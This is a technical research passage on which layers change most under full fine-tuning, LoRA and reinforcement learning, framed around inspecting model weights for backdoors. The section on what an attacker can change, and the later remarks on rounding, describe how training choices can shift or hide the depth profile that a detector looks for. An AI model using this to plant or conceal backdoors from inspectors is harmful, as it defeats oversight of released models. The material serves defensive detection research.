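The constant τ is 0.001, so each training step moves every layer by 0.1% of the norm of its weights. If a layer's weights have a norm of 100 and AdamW's step has a length of 0.02, the control lengthens the step to 0.1. If another layer has a norm of 50 and a step of 0.2, the control shortens it to 0.05. The next batch of text then goes through the adjusted model. The rule comes from optimizers such as LARS. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) explains that these optimizers use it to keep layers with unusually large gradients from taking oversized steps.

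If larger late updates were the whole cause, the slope should disappear. It did in some models but not in others:

| Model | Block type | Language modelling, standard | Language modelling, equal-step | SimCSE, standard | SimCSE, equal-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | sequential | 0.265 | 0.238 | 0.546 | 0.668 |
| OPT-125m | sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| GPT-2 medium | sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 | 0.849 | −0.006 |
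| Pythia-160m | parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.418 | −0.106 |
| CodeGen-350M | parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 | 0.397 | −0.146 |
| OPT-1.3B | sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 | 0.216 | not run |
| Pythia-1.4B | parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 | 0.323 | not run |

The block types differ in the order of operations within a layer. In a sequential block, the attention part adds its output to the stream, and the MLP then reads the updated stream. In a parallel block, both parts read the same stream, and the layer adds their outputs together:

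sequential: y = x + Attention(x), then x_new = y + MLP(y)

parallel: x_new = x + Attention(x) + MLP(x)

Among the five smaller models, the slope persisted in 10 of 12 sequential cases and, by Billa's count, in 2 of 8 parallel ones. This looks like an effect of block type, but the larger models don't support a general rule. OPT's slope fell to a third of its earlier value, while Pythia's rose from zero to +0.265, so Pythia, the parallel model, now had the steeper slope. OPT and Pythia also differ in their training data and tokenizers, and each equal-step result comes from a single run. As Billa acknowledges, showing that block type causes the difference would require comparing models that are otherwise alike.

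### Problems with the control

The control affected how much the models changed as well as where they changed. Billa chose τ to give about the same total change as standard training, but for language modelling in Pythia-160m the average distance over the seven depths was 0.71 with the control and 0.14 without it. In GPT-2 medium, the control roughly doubled the average distance. The slopes in the two columns therefore come from changes of different sizes.

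This is a particular problem for the contrastive results. In OPT-125m, ordinary SimCSE training changed the activations near the input by only 0.009. With the control, that distance was 1.19, not far from the maximum of √2, and it stayed above 1.1 up to 90% depth. Billa attributes this to contrastive objectives giving the early layers of these models almost no gradient, so that the control scales up what is mostly noise. When nearly every layer has changed almost as much as it can, there is little room for a positive slope. The collapse shows that forcing large updates on the early layers can scramble them, but it is weak evidence about why ordinary training barely changes them.

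The distance can also vary with depth when the slope is zero. For language modelling in Pythia-160m under the control, it rose from 0.37 near the input to 0.96 at 40% depth, then fell to 0.48 at the output, but a straight line fitted to these values is flat.

The control equalizes the length of each step but not the total change in the weights. The runs had about 15,600 steps, each changing a layer's weights by 0.1%. If the steps pointed in random directions, a layer would end up about 12.5% away from its original weights (0.1% times the square root of the number of steps). If most steps pointed in similar directions, it would move much further. A layer with consistent gradients can therefore still change more than one with noisy gradients.

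Even if fine-tuning changed every layer's weights equally, the profile would not be flat, because changes accumulate along the residual stream, as in the four-layer example earlier. So a slope that remains after the control is not, by itself, evidence that the late layers are special.

If each layer adds an equal, independent change, the total should grow with the square root of depth, or by a factor of 1.9 between 25% and 90% depth. The equal-step measurements for GPT-2 medium match this, with the distance growing from 0.159 to 0.308. The distance then jumped to 1.07 at the output, which this kind of accumulation cannot explain. Between 25% and 90% depth, the distance grew by a factor of 2.9 in OPT-125m, more than predicted, and 1.5 in BERT-base, less than predicted. These comparisons are only suggestive, because real layers amplify and damp the changes that reach them. Applying random updates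 of the same size to every layer would give a better baseline, but the study did not do this.

### Change in the final layer

The jump in GPT-2 is part of a wider difference between architectures. Billa calculated how much of the total CKA-based change across the seven depths occurred at the last one. Averaged over objectives and the five ordinary training conditions, this share was 37% to 57% in the three BERT-type models, 47% in Pythia-160m, 56% in CodeGen, 57% in RWKV, 69% in Mamba, 98% in GPT-2 medium and essentially 100% in OPT-125m.

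The most extreme figures depend on the metric. For small changes, 1 − CKA grows roughly with the square of the change, which makes a peak look sharper. Measured by Procrustes distance in the standard language-modelling runs, 62% of GPT-2's change and 56% of OPT's is at the output, compared with 28% of Pythia's. Change is still most concentrated in the sequential decoders, GPT-2 and OPT, but their earlier layers also changed.

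Billa suggests, as a heuristic, that sequential blocks concentrate task-specific change in the final layer, while parallel blocks let it spread across layers. The way change is measured could also contribute. GPT-2 normalizes the residual stream once more after its last layer. If the final measurement is taken after that step, it may reveal differences that were hidden at earlier layers by a few very large activations.

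### Evidence for task-specific late layers

Some evidence for the explanation based on pretrained structure doesn't rely on the control. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) used CKA to find the layers of a pretrained model where the representation shifts most from one layer to the next. Fine-tuning affected those same layers most, and for a given model this held across tasks. Since these layers can be identified before fine-tuning, something about the pretrained model must help determine where the changes occur. It could be the features stored in those layers or their tendency to amplify any disturbance.

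Billa also removed from BERT-base the single direction that best distinguished sentences with and without negation. This brought pairs of nearly identical sentences closer together by 3% at layer 3 and by 10% at layer 11, so the late layers represented the distinction more strongly. Billa then tested how many of the top layers had to be trained to come within 5% of the loss from full fine-tuning. Next-sentence prediction in BERT needed one layer, masked-word prediction six of the twelve, and SimCSE all of them. Training only the late layers is therefore enough for some objectives, particularly when the pretrained model already has a suitable output layer.

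Larger weight changes in later layers aren't independent evidence of where features are stored. *The Observer Effect in World Models*, the study of a small transformer that predicts orbits, interprets the large changes in blocks 5 to 10 as a sign that fine-tuning was overwriting the model's high-level physics. That may be right, but larger updates to those blocks would produce the same pattern whatever they contained.

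The two explanations may not be fully separable. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory in which the relative size of the initial weights in different layers affects whether a network reuses its pretrained features, refines them, or does both. In this theory, smaller initial weights in the earlier layers allow the network to do both. If real language models behave similarly, the structure left by pre-training partly determines how each layer responds to later updates.

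### What an attacker can change

Larger updates to the later layers, accumulation and pretrained structure probably all contribute, in proportions that vary with the model and the objective. An attacker can't easily alter the pretrained model's structure, but chooses the learning rates, the optimizer and which weights to freeze.

In Billa's runs, such choices sometimes changed the profile greatly. When Pythia-160m was trained with SimCSE, the last depth had 7% of the CKA-based change if every layer was trainable and 93% if the lower half was frozen. For next-word prediction in the same model, freezing only the normalization parameters moved the largest change from the output to 25% depth. A detector that looks for a particular depth profile therefore depends partly on the attacker's training choices. However, none of these runs implanted a backdoor, and the damage to early layers in the contrastive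 runs suggests that forcing changes into unusual places can harm the model.

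## Does LoRA change the same layers as full fine-tuning?

An attacker using LoRA can choose which layers change, because only the matrices they select get an adapter (the pair of small matrices that LoRA trains). When every layer has an adapter, the few published studies disagree about which layers change most. One found the largest changes in the early layers, another found them in the late layers, and a third found hardly any difference between layers.

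### One adapter in a 28-layer model

Suppose someone fine-tunes a 28-layer model with a single adapter, in layer 20. All of the weight change is then in layer 20, whatever the training data. The activations match the base model's through layer 19 and can differ from layer 20 onwards, even though the last eight layers are frozen. If the trainer puts the adapter in layer 3 instead, all of the weight change is in layer 3, and the activations can differ from layer 3 onwards.

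Moving an adapter can also change what the model learns. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) covers single-layer adapters in Ouro-1.4B, a model that passes its input through the same layers several times. The score, called reach, is measured in lines of a problem. When the model made four passes and the adapter was active only in the last one, reach was 21.6 with the adapter at layer 6 and 2.6 with it at layer 20, compared with 2.5 for the frozen model. The adapter at layer 20 had learned the answer format but almost nothing else.

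Developers often leave layers without adapters for ordinary reasons. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) put adapters in 8 of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They chose the layers by switching off each layer's attention and MLP outputs in the base model and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Average accuracy on commonsense questions was 59.1%, compared with 56.9% for adapters of the same rank in all 28 layers. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) reports that adapters in only the last five layers of the same model won 57% of comparisons against all-layer LoRA. A model is therefore not suspicious just because twenty or more of its layers exactly match the base.

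Adapters do not always work best in the layers whose activations change most. Billa compared adapters in those layers with the same number of trained weights in randomly chosen layers. In BERT-base, the random layers did better on masked-word prediction, with a final loss of 2.31 compared with 2.44. In Mamba, where change is more concentrated near the output, adapters in the most-changed layers did better in five of six comparisons. Spreading the same number of weights over all layers usually worked better than either choice.

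### Large early changes in a 70B model

*Memorization* (Ma, Domingo and colleagues, 2025) studied whether language models can recite books from their training data. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct normally does this badly because its later training discourages it. After being fine-tuned to continue 1,000 passages from 43 books word for word, the model could reproduce much of several other well-known books, including *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

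Rank-16 adapters on all seven attention and MLP matrices in each of the 80 layers gave 560 weight differences. About 14% of the individual weights changed by more than 1% of their original size, and 0.15% changed by more than 100%. The large relative changes were heavily concentrated in the earliest layers, where they were about seven times as common in the attention matrices as in the MLPs.

Ma and colleagues conclude that a sparse, localized update was enough to restore the model's recall. But a tiny change to every weight could also have produced the overall figures, because even a tiny change is a large percentage of a weight near zero. If the weights follow a bell curve and fine-tuning changes each one by 0.19% of the curve's standard deviation, about 0.15% of the weights will be so close to zero that they change by more than 100%, and about 15% will change by more than 1%. These percentages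 almost exactly match the reported figures.

The early layers may show a larger relative change than the late ones because they received larger updates or because their original weights were smaller. Either way, a large relative change doesn't show that the early layers restored the recall. Testing that would require putting their base weights back, which the study doesn't report doing. In *Frames2LoRA* (2026), where a separate network generates LoRA weights to store the content of a video, some early layers received large updates, but removing those updates one layer at a time had little effect on the score.

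### Larger late changes in a 120B model

In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) found more change near the output, with more than half of the squared weight change in their released model in the last third of the layers. They fine-tuned NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3.5 on successful coding sessions to make it better at using tools and finishing tasks. The model has 88 layers, of which 8 are attention layers, 40 are Mamba layers and 40 are mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Every layer had at least one rank-32 adapter, but in the mixture-of-experts layers the adapters covered only the shared experts, which process every token.

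That figure describes the weights after rounding. Computers store weights with limited precision, so a change disappears if it is less than half the gap between two neighbouring storable values. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, a weight has to change by roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of its size to round to the next value. The typical change in this adapter was far smaller, and only 2.6% of the adapted weights differed from the base model's after rounding. Rounding removed 66% of the update, measured by norm.

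NVIDIA also publishes a compressed version of the model, which stores the attention and Mamba weights in 8 bits and the experts in 4. When Sandha and colleagues merged the same adapter into that version, 93% of the update disappeared and the shared experts did not change at all. The norms they report imply the following shares of the squared weight change:

| Where the adapter's change falls | Attention | Mamba | Shared experts |
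|---|---|---|---|
| Before rounding | 6% | 58% | 36% |
| After rounding to BF16 | 6% | 52% | 43% |
| After rounding to the compressed version | 20% | 80% | 0% |

An inspector who subtracts the base weights from a released model sees only the rounded change, so the same adapter can produce different profiles in different releases. Rounding might also affect the depth profile, because the representable values around small weights are closer together and less of a given change is lost. The paper reports how much of the change is lost for each kind of matrix but not for each layer, so it is unclear how much of the concentration in late layers existed before rounding.

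Rounding can also remove the trained behaviour. The released model, which was trained with rounding at every step, scored 69.1 on a test of command-line tasks. An ordinary LoRA adapter, trained on the same data and then merged, kept the same share of its update but scored 63.5, about the same as the base model's 63.3 under the same test conditions. An attacker who keeps a backdoor's weight changes very small might lose the backdoor in the same way.

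However, this update was unusually small, at about 0.009% of the size of the weights it modified before rounding. Peng and colleagues measured relative changes of around 0.5% in their LoRA-trained mathematics model, more than fifty times larger. Rounding would remove much less of a change that size, and that model's profile was also nearly flat.

### Comparisons on the same data

These three studies used different models and tasks, and none included a fully fine-tuned model for comparison. Billa, however, trained the same models on the same text with both full fine-tuning and LoRA (rank-8 adapters in all layers). Representations changed more in layers closer to the output in every LoRA run, as they did with full fine-tuning.

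The slopes were sometimes almost identical. For masked-word prediction in BERT-base, the slope averaged 0.259 across five training conditions, including LoRA, with a standard deviation of 0.004, so the LoRA slope must have been within about 0.01 of the average. Slopes varied more in other models, such as CodeGen. But these are measurements of activations, so they don't show whether LoRA and full fine-tuning change the same weights.

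*NormTune*, by Li, Hu and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on weights. In a 32-billion-parameter model, LoRA's changes fell furthest short of full fine-tuning's in the early layers, so on that data LoRA shifted the balance of change towards the later layers. This is compatible with the early concentration in the book study, because a LoRA model's largest relative changes can be in its early layers even if full fine-tuning would have changed those layers more.

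*Not How Many, But Which* (2026) is another reason to be careful when comparing weights with activations. Its method trains a small subset of LoRA parameters, and most of those it selected were in the lower layers. But applying the model's output matrix to the activations at each depth showed that the predictions had changed most in the later layers.

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) compares how LoRA and full fine-tuning change circuits, the sets of connected components that carry out a task. The circuits developed in very similar ways under both methods, and in both cases the connections changed more than the components. This suggests that the methods can reach similar solutions, but it doesn't show how much each layer changes.

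### What LISA measured

*LISA* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an older paper, is often cited as evidence that LoRA concentrates its changes at the two ends of the network. The paper compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B on the same instruction data. Under LoRA, the norm of the embedding layer or the output layer was often hundreds of times larger than those of the layers between them. Full fine-tuning did not produce such a large gap.

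But the quantity they defined is the average size of a layer's weights during training:

mean weight norm = (1/T) Σ ‖θ_t‖

Here θ_t is the layer's weights after step t, and T is the number of steps. If a layer's norm grows from 100 to 101, this measure gives a value near 100. A layer with large weights scores highly even if it is frozen.

The gap between the two methods is also hard to interpret. Both start from the same weights and usually change them only slightly, so the norms of the complete weights should be similar. One possible explanation, which the formula neither confirms nor rules out, is that the LoRA curve shows only the small adapter matrices in the middle layers but full-size matrices at the ends.

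Pan and colleagues used the pattern to design a training method that always updates the embedding and output layers and updates a few randomly selected middle layers at a time. The method performed well on several benchmarks, which is evidence that it works but doesn't establish where LoRA changes a model's weights.

### How much smaller are LoRA's changes?

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found that full fine-tuning changed a model's weights about seven times as much as LoRA did, relative to their original size. The ratio was 7.3 for the MLP matrices and 6.8 for the attention matrices, so the balance between the two was similar under both methods. LoRA did not change the embedding matrix, the output matrix or the normalization weights, because they had no adapters. Full fine-tuning changed all three, although the embeddings changed only about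 a quarter as much as the MLPs.

The factor of seven comes from comparing two very different runs. Both used reinforcement learning on mathematics, but the LoRA run used a 4-bit base model with 32 billion parameters and lasted 100 steps, while the full fine-tuning run used a model with 14 billion parameters and lasted 200 steps. Doubling the number of steps could account for up to a twofold difference if the updates all pointed in the same direction, and the settings could account for more. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) explains that the size of a LoRA update depends mainly on the scaling constant α, which the developer chooses. Verma gives no figures by layer.

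LoRA's smaller changes may have helped preserve other abilities. On a hard mathematics competition, with long reasoning allowed, the model's score fell from 0.458 to 0.222 after full fine-tuning. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA scored 0.467. Verma attributes the difference to the embedding and output matrices, which only full fine-tuning changed. Full fine-tuning's larger changes to the rest of the model could equally be the cause, since no run tested the two separately.

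LoRA can also change a weight matrix in a different way from full fine-tuning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) analyses each matrix's singular vectors, which are the directions in which the matrix acts, ranked by strength. After LoRA training, some of the strongest directions were unlike any in the base model. The paper calls these intruder dimensions and reports none after full fine-tuning. They were also absent from a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics with a very high LoRA rank of 2,048. An inspector might therefore be able to tell the two methods apart even if both spread their changes across the layers in the same way.

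### Why the profiles disagree

One likely reason for the difference is that the models learned different tasks. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), models learned a task that depended on a signal at a known layer. The LoRA updates to the MLPs were largest in that layer, and the updates to the attention matrices were generally largest in the next one. Restoring word-for-word recall may likewise require changes at different depths than improving a coding agent's actions.

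Where LoRA changes the weights also depends on which matrices get adapters. Zuo and colleagues trained a 24-layer model with adapters only on the attention matrices, so the MLP weights did not change. Even so, interventions on the MLP outputs accounted for 58% of the measured effect on the model's predictions, and interventions on attention accounted for 42%. The MLPs were processing activations that the attention adapters had changed.

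The same study ranked the layers by importance on four datasets. Only the first three layers were in the top seven every time, and two datasets shared about four of their top seven on average. The base model's rankings were similar, so this isn't good evidence that LoRA made its most useful changes in the early layers. Disrupting an early layer can damage everything after it, whether or not the layer has an adapter.

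The remaining disagreement could come from how the papers measured change. Ma and colleagues compared each change with the original weight, whereas Sandha and colleagues added up squared changes without adjusting for the size of each layer's weights. That difference alone can affect how change appears to vary with depth. Neither paper reports both measures, so their results may not conflict.

The evidence is too limited to define a normal pattern of LoRA weight changes across layers. It includes only one direct layer-by-layer comparison of weight changes under LoRA and full fine-tuning, which measured absolute changes on a single dataset. An inspector who knows which layers had adapters can rule out changes in the others, but has little basis for predicting which adapted layers changed most.

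## Where do RLHF and other reinforcement learning make their changes?

Reinforcement learning seems to change a similar share of the weights in every layer, although the activations usually change most near the output. Most of this evidence comes from models trained on problems with checkable answers, such as school mathematics. The few results from models trained on human preferences suggest that the changes are concentrated more in the middle layers.

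### Preference training and checkable answers

In the original form of RLHF, an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model using scores from the reward model, which predicts people's preferences. PPO also limits how much each update can change the language model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward model. It trains on pairs of existing answers to the same prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, with the loss

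loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)] )

Here π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Before training, the two models are identical, so the loss is log 2, about 0.693. It falls as the model gives relatively more probability to the preferred answers. DPO isn't strictly reinforcement learning, because the model doesn't write answers during training, but studies of weight changes usually group the two together.

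For checkable answers, developers often use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one problem, a program gives each a reward r, and GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one answer in four is correct, it gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

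The name of the algorithm doesn't always reveal the kind of reward, since PPO also works with automatic scores.

### How many weights change?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after training with seven algorithms, including PPO, DPO and GRPO. They counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 10⁻⁵. By that rule, 68.5% to 96% of the weights stayed the same in the ten models of their main comparison. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. (An appendix lists several more preference-trained models, one of them at only 53%.)

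In two models, one trained with DPO and the other on mathematics with a method called PRIME, every layer had a similar share of changed weights. The only exception was the normalization weights, which hardly changed.

The weight differences also had nearly full rank, averaging over 99% of the maximum in the four models tested. An update can be both sparse and full-rank. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with nonzero entries along its whole diagonal and zeros elsewhere has full rank, although 99.98% of its entries are zero. LoRA updates, by contrast, have low rank but can change every entry of a matrix. The nearly full rank is weak evidence that the update was complicated, because computers round each stored weight separately, and the rounding errors alone can give a low-rank update nearly full rank.

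Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the DPO and PRIME training, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. Average scores were 1.6 and 2.4 points higher than after full training, so the other weights had contributed little. This doesn't yet reduce the compute needed for training, because finding the right weights took a full training run.

The training data seem to affect how many weights change more than the algorithm does. Ordinary supervised training on a model's own correct answers changed about 9% of its weights. In two other tests, DPO on answers unlike the model's own changed over 90%. An inspector therefore can't reliably tell from the share of changed weights whether a model has had reinforcement learning.

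### The dispute over the threshold

A fixed tolerance treats large and small weights very differently. A change of 10⁻⁵ is 0.05% of a weight of 0.02, but 2% of a weight of 0.0005. In the 16-bit BF16 format, the next storable value after 0.0005 is only about 0.000004 away, so the tolerance hides some real changes. Mukherjee and colleagues also report the results for stricter tolerances, which make a large difference for some models:

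| Model | Training | Unchanged at 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged at 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO, mathematics | 69% | 68% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO, preferences | 81% | 76% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO, mathematics | 81% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | SimPO, a relative of DPO | 89% | 59% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO, preferences | 96% | 72% |

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a relative tolerance instead, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by at most 0.1% of its size. In BF16, this means the stored value is exactly the same. By this rule, 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

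*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study that uses the 10⁻⁵ tolerance, includes two of their models. For DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, the share of unchanged weights is 77.4% by the fixed rule and 53.8% by the relative rule. For the coding model DeepCoder, it is 70.3% and 45.5%. The paper also lists a supervised model with 60% of its weights unchanged and a reinforcement-learning model with 47%, so the shares for the two kinds of training overlap.

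Many of the "unchanged" weights probably did receive updates, but ones too small to survive rounding, as *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains. Reinforcement learning needs low learning rates, and the paper's GRPO runs became unstable above about 0.000005. Zhu and colleagues used 0.000001, and at that rate an AdamW step moves a weight by about the same amount when successive gradients agree. Even if the trainer adds up the steps in a more precise copy, a weight of 0.02 needs about sixty steps in the same direction before its rounded value changes, while a weight of 0.0005 needs two.

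Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that it mostly disappears when the weights are stored in 32 bits. This is strong evidence against Mukherjee and colleagues' view that about 70% of the weights are never touched.

Zhu and colleagues think training itself favors certain weights and rounding only makes this visible. They compared which weights had changed in the thirteenth layer of five models trained from the same starting point on different data. For each pair of models, they divided the number of weights changed in both by the number changed in either. This ratio averaged between 0.55 and 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. Rounding could explain some of the extra overlap, because small weights change more easily in every run.

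To test whether the structure of the pretrained weights was the cause, they rotated or reordered parts of two layers without changing the model's behaviour. After training, the overlap with an unmodified run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high elsewhere. However, reordering moves weights to new positions, and rotation changes which weights are small, so the overlap would have fallen even if rounding were the only cause.

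Verma goes further and argues that there is no distinct subnetwork. Verma counted a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix. No weight moved that far in the two mathematics runs described earlier, one with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning. Verma concludes that reinforcement learning makes tiny shifts throughout the model.

But the two counts don't contradict each other, because Verma's threshold for counting a weight as changed is much higher. If the weights in a matrix have a standard deviation of 0.02, Verma's threshold is 0.0002, twenty times Mukherjee and colleagues' threshold. A fifth of the weights could pass the lower threshold without any passing the higher one. Verma's runs were also short, at 100 and 200 steps. With a learning rate of 0.000001 and one update per step, 200 steps could move a weight by only about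 0.0002. Verma also measured no supervised run, so the result doesn't show how the two kinds of training differ.

The size of the subnetwork therefore depends on the threshold, the storage format and the learning rate, and the weights outside it may also have changed slightly. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is more reliable. When researchers count changes the same way for both, reinforcement learning usually changes fewer stored values, probably because its updates are smaller.

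The finding that changed values are spread evenly across layers also holds, but it doesn't guarantee that every layer changes by the same amount. After the same update, a layer with small weights will show more changed values than a layer with large weights. Wu and colleagues found a similarly even spread in 7-billion-parameter models trained on checkable answers. The embedding and output matrices changed little in those models, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed the output matrix substantially.

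Some layers can also matter more than others even when the weight changes are spread evenly, as Zheng and colleagues showed by swapping layers between two reinforcement-learning models.

### Training on human preferences

Chen, Dong and Zhang (2026), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, tested which layers DPO works best on. They trained on 10,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences. They placed LoRA adapters on the attention matrices of a block of consecutive layers, nine of the 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and eleven of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. They tried eight positions for the block in each model, with three training runs per position.

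Adapters worked best in the middle layers of Qwen and in a slightly earlier block of Llama. From a starting loss of 0.693, Qwen reached 0.692 on held-out pairs with adapters in layers 0 to 8, 0.675 with layers 13 to 21, and 0.685 with layers 19 to 27. Llama reached 0.656 with layers 6 to 16 but stayed above 0.681 with either of the two deepest blocks. All of these gains are modest, and even with adapters in its best block, Qwen favoured the preferred answer in only 62% of the held-out pairs.

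The team also trained adapters in every layer and then switched off all but a third of them. The table shows how much of the improvement in the loss remained:

| Adapters left on | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Early third | 15.7% | 49.7% |
| Middle third | 76.5% | 64.5% |
| Late third | 29.1% | 12.7% |

Each column adds up to more than 100%, so the contributions of the three groups overlap. In an exploratory analysis of the same kind of training, the weight changes were largest in the middle layers. Llama also had a second cluster of larger changes in its late layers.

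The layers that reduce the DPO loss most may not be the ones that most affect what the model writes. Switching off the early third of Llama's adapters lowered an AI judge's rating of its answers by 0.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, while switching off the middle third made no clear difference. Two other AI judges preferred Llama with adapters in every layer to Llama with adapters only in the block chosen by the search.

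There is less evidence for PPO, and none of these studies reports how much each layer changes when the reward model is trained on human judgements. The PPO model in Mukherjee and colleagues' main comparison learned from automatic scores for mathematics, not from human preferences. Zhu and colleagues examined two Llama models trained on preference data with DPO and SimPO. The strongest directions in the models' weight matrices had barely rotated, as in models trained on checkable answers, but this doesn't show which layers changed most.

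### Gradients under GRPO

The gradients in one GRPO experiment were also spread fairly evenly. Sawant (2026), in *When Gradient Importance Lies*, trained the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics, with LoRA adapters of the same rank in every layer. The 30% of layers with the largest gradients had 35.7% of the total, slightly more than the 30% that equal gradients would give. The largest layer's gradient was 2.17 times the smallest's. Layers 9 to 18, 36% of the layers, had 43% of the total.

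Sawant contrasts this with a study of supervised fine-tuning by Shi and colleagues, in which the top 30% of layers had more than 80% of the gradient. But Sawant didn't run supervised training on the same model and data, so the difference may not come from the training method. The slight peak in the middle layers may also come from the model family, since gradients from ordinary mathematics examples peak there in Qwen2.5 models too.

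The adapters themselves affect these measurements. When Sawant assigned ranks to the layers at random, layers with higher ranks had larger gradients, and a layer's rank had a correlation of 0.97 with its share of the total gradient. AdamW also adjusts for gradient size, so even a real difference in gradients may not produce an equal difference in weight changes.

### Activations under GRPO

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked individual features in Qwen2.5-1.5B as it learned mathematics through GRPO. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few learned directions, or features. A feature often corresponds to something recognizable, such as a paragraph break. For each layer they studied, they trained one autoencoder on activations from the base model and all the checkpoints,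 so that a feature meant the same thing throughout training. A feature's drift is the change in its average activation.

The largest feature drift rose from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27, near the output. The team had first scaled each layer's activations to a standard size, so the rise isn't simply due to longer vectors in later layers. Most of the features that grew were related to layout, such as new reasoning steps and the symbols that mark off formulas.

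Du and colleagues then added the directions of these features to the base model's activations at layer 27. The share of answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 5% to 19%, compared with 17.5% after GRPO. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. Changing late activations can therefore reproduce much of the effect of a short GRPO run, although GRPO may cause those activation changes by altering weights in earlier layers.

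Activations also changed most near the output in a smaller model. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained by GRPO, using 400 mathematics problems and trivia questions. The average cosine distance between the two models' activations was 0.013 at layer 1 and 0.511 at the last layer, layer 28. Nabi didn't train the GRPO version, so some of the distance may come from other differences in how the two models were made.

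Another of Nabi's measures changed most in the middle of the network. At each layer, Nabi found the direction from the average trivia question to the average mathematics problem and compared it between the two models. The cosine similarity fell to 0.17 near layer 15, an angle of about 80 degrees, and partly recovered in later layers. A simple classifier could still separate the two kinds of question almost perfectly after GRPO, so the model had kept the information but encoded it differently. Part of the dip may come from the method, because even within the original model, two ways of finding this direction agreed least near layer 15.

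Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, also found a reorganization in the middle layers. They used GRPO to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B to play tic-tac-toe, and made maps in which boards with similar activations lie close together. They then scored how cleanly the main axis of each map separated the boards by various properties. At layer 12, training lowered the score for whose turn it was from 5,285 to 316 and raised the score for how far the game had progressed from 274 to 2,330. In the late layers of the trained model, the boards again separated prominently by whose turn it was. The maps come from t-SNE, which distorts distances, so the exact scores mean little.

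### How the results fit together

Weight changes spread evenly across layers can still produce activation changes concentrated in late layers, because each layer adds its own change to those already in the residual stream. As a rough check, if the change in each activation vector is perpendicular to the original, Nabi's cosine distances of 0.013 and 0.511 correspond to changes of about 16% and 178% of the original vector's length, an elevenfold rise. Equal changes from each of the 28 layers would produce about a fivefold rise if they pointed in independent directions and a 28-fold rise if they all pointed the same way. The elevenfold rise falls between the two, so it doesn't require larger weight changes near the output, although it doesn't rule them out.

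Chen, Dong and Zhang's experiment shows this more directly. When only the middle third of the network had adapters, the activations began to drift around the middle, and the drift continued through the later layers even though their weights were frozen.

The middle-layer results for GRPO are also consistent with the late drift, because they measure something else. The direction that separates two groups of inputs depends on the difference between the groups' average activation vectors. That difference may be small compared with the vectors, so a modest change to the vectors can rotate the direction a long way. Nagar and Tan measured which property was most prominent at each layer, which can also change without the vectors moving far.

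One disagreement that is harder to resolve is whether DPO changes the weights evenly across layers or mostly in the middle layers. Mukherjee and colleagues counted changed weights after full fine-tuning, while Chen, Dong and Zhang measured the size of the changes to attention matrices under LoRA. Either the different measurements or the different training methods could explain the mismatch, and settling it would take both measurements on the same model and data.

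Results also conflict on how much GRPO changes a model's activations. Du and colleagues describe the drift as small and limited to a few features, whereas Nabi found that the average activation vector in the last layer had turned by about 60 degrees. The two studies used different models, measures and training runs. Changes accumulating from layer to layer can't explain the gap, because both results come from the end of the network.

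The even spread is the more useful result for someone inspecting weights. They should expect full reinforcement learning to change some weights in every layer, so checking only the last few layers would miss most of the changes. If a whole block of layers exactly matches the base model, the developer probably froze those layers or used adapters elsewhere.

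## Which layers do weight-based backdoor detectors read?

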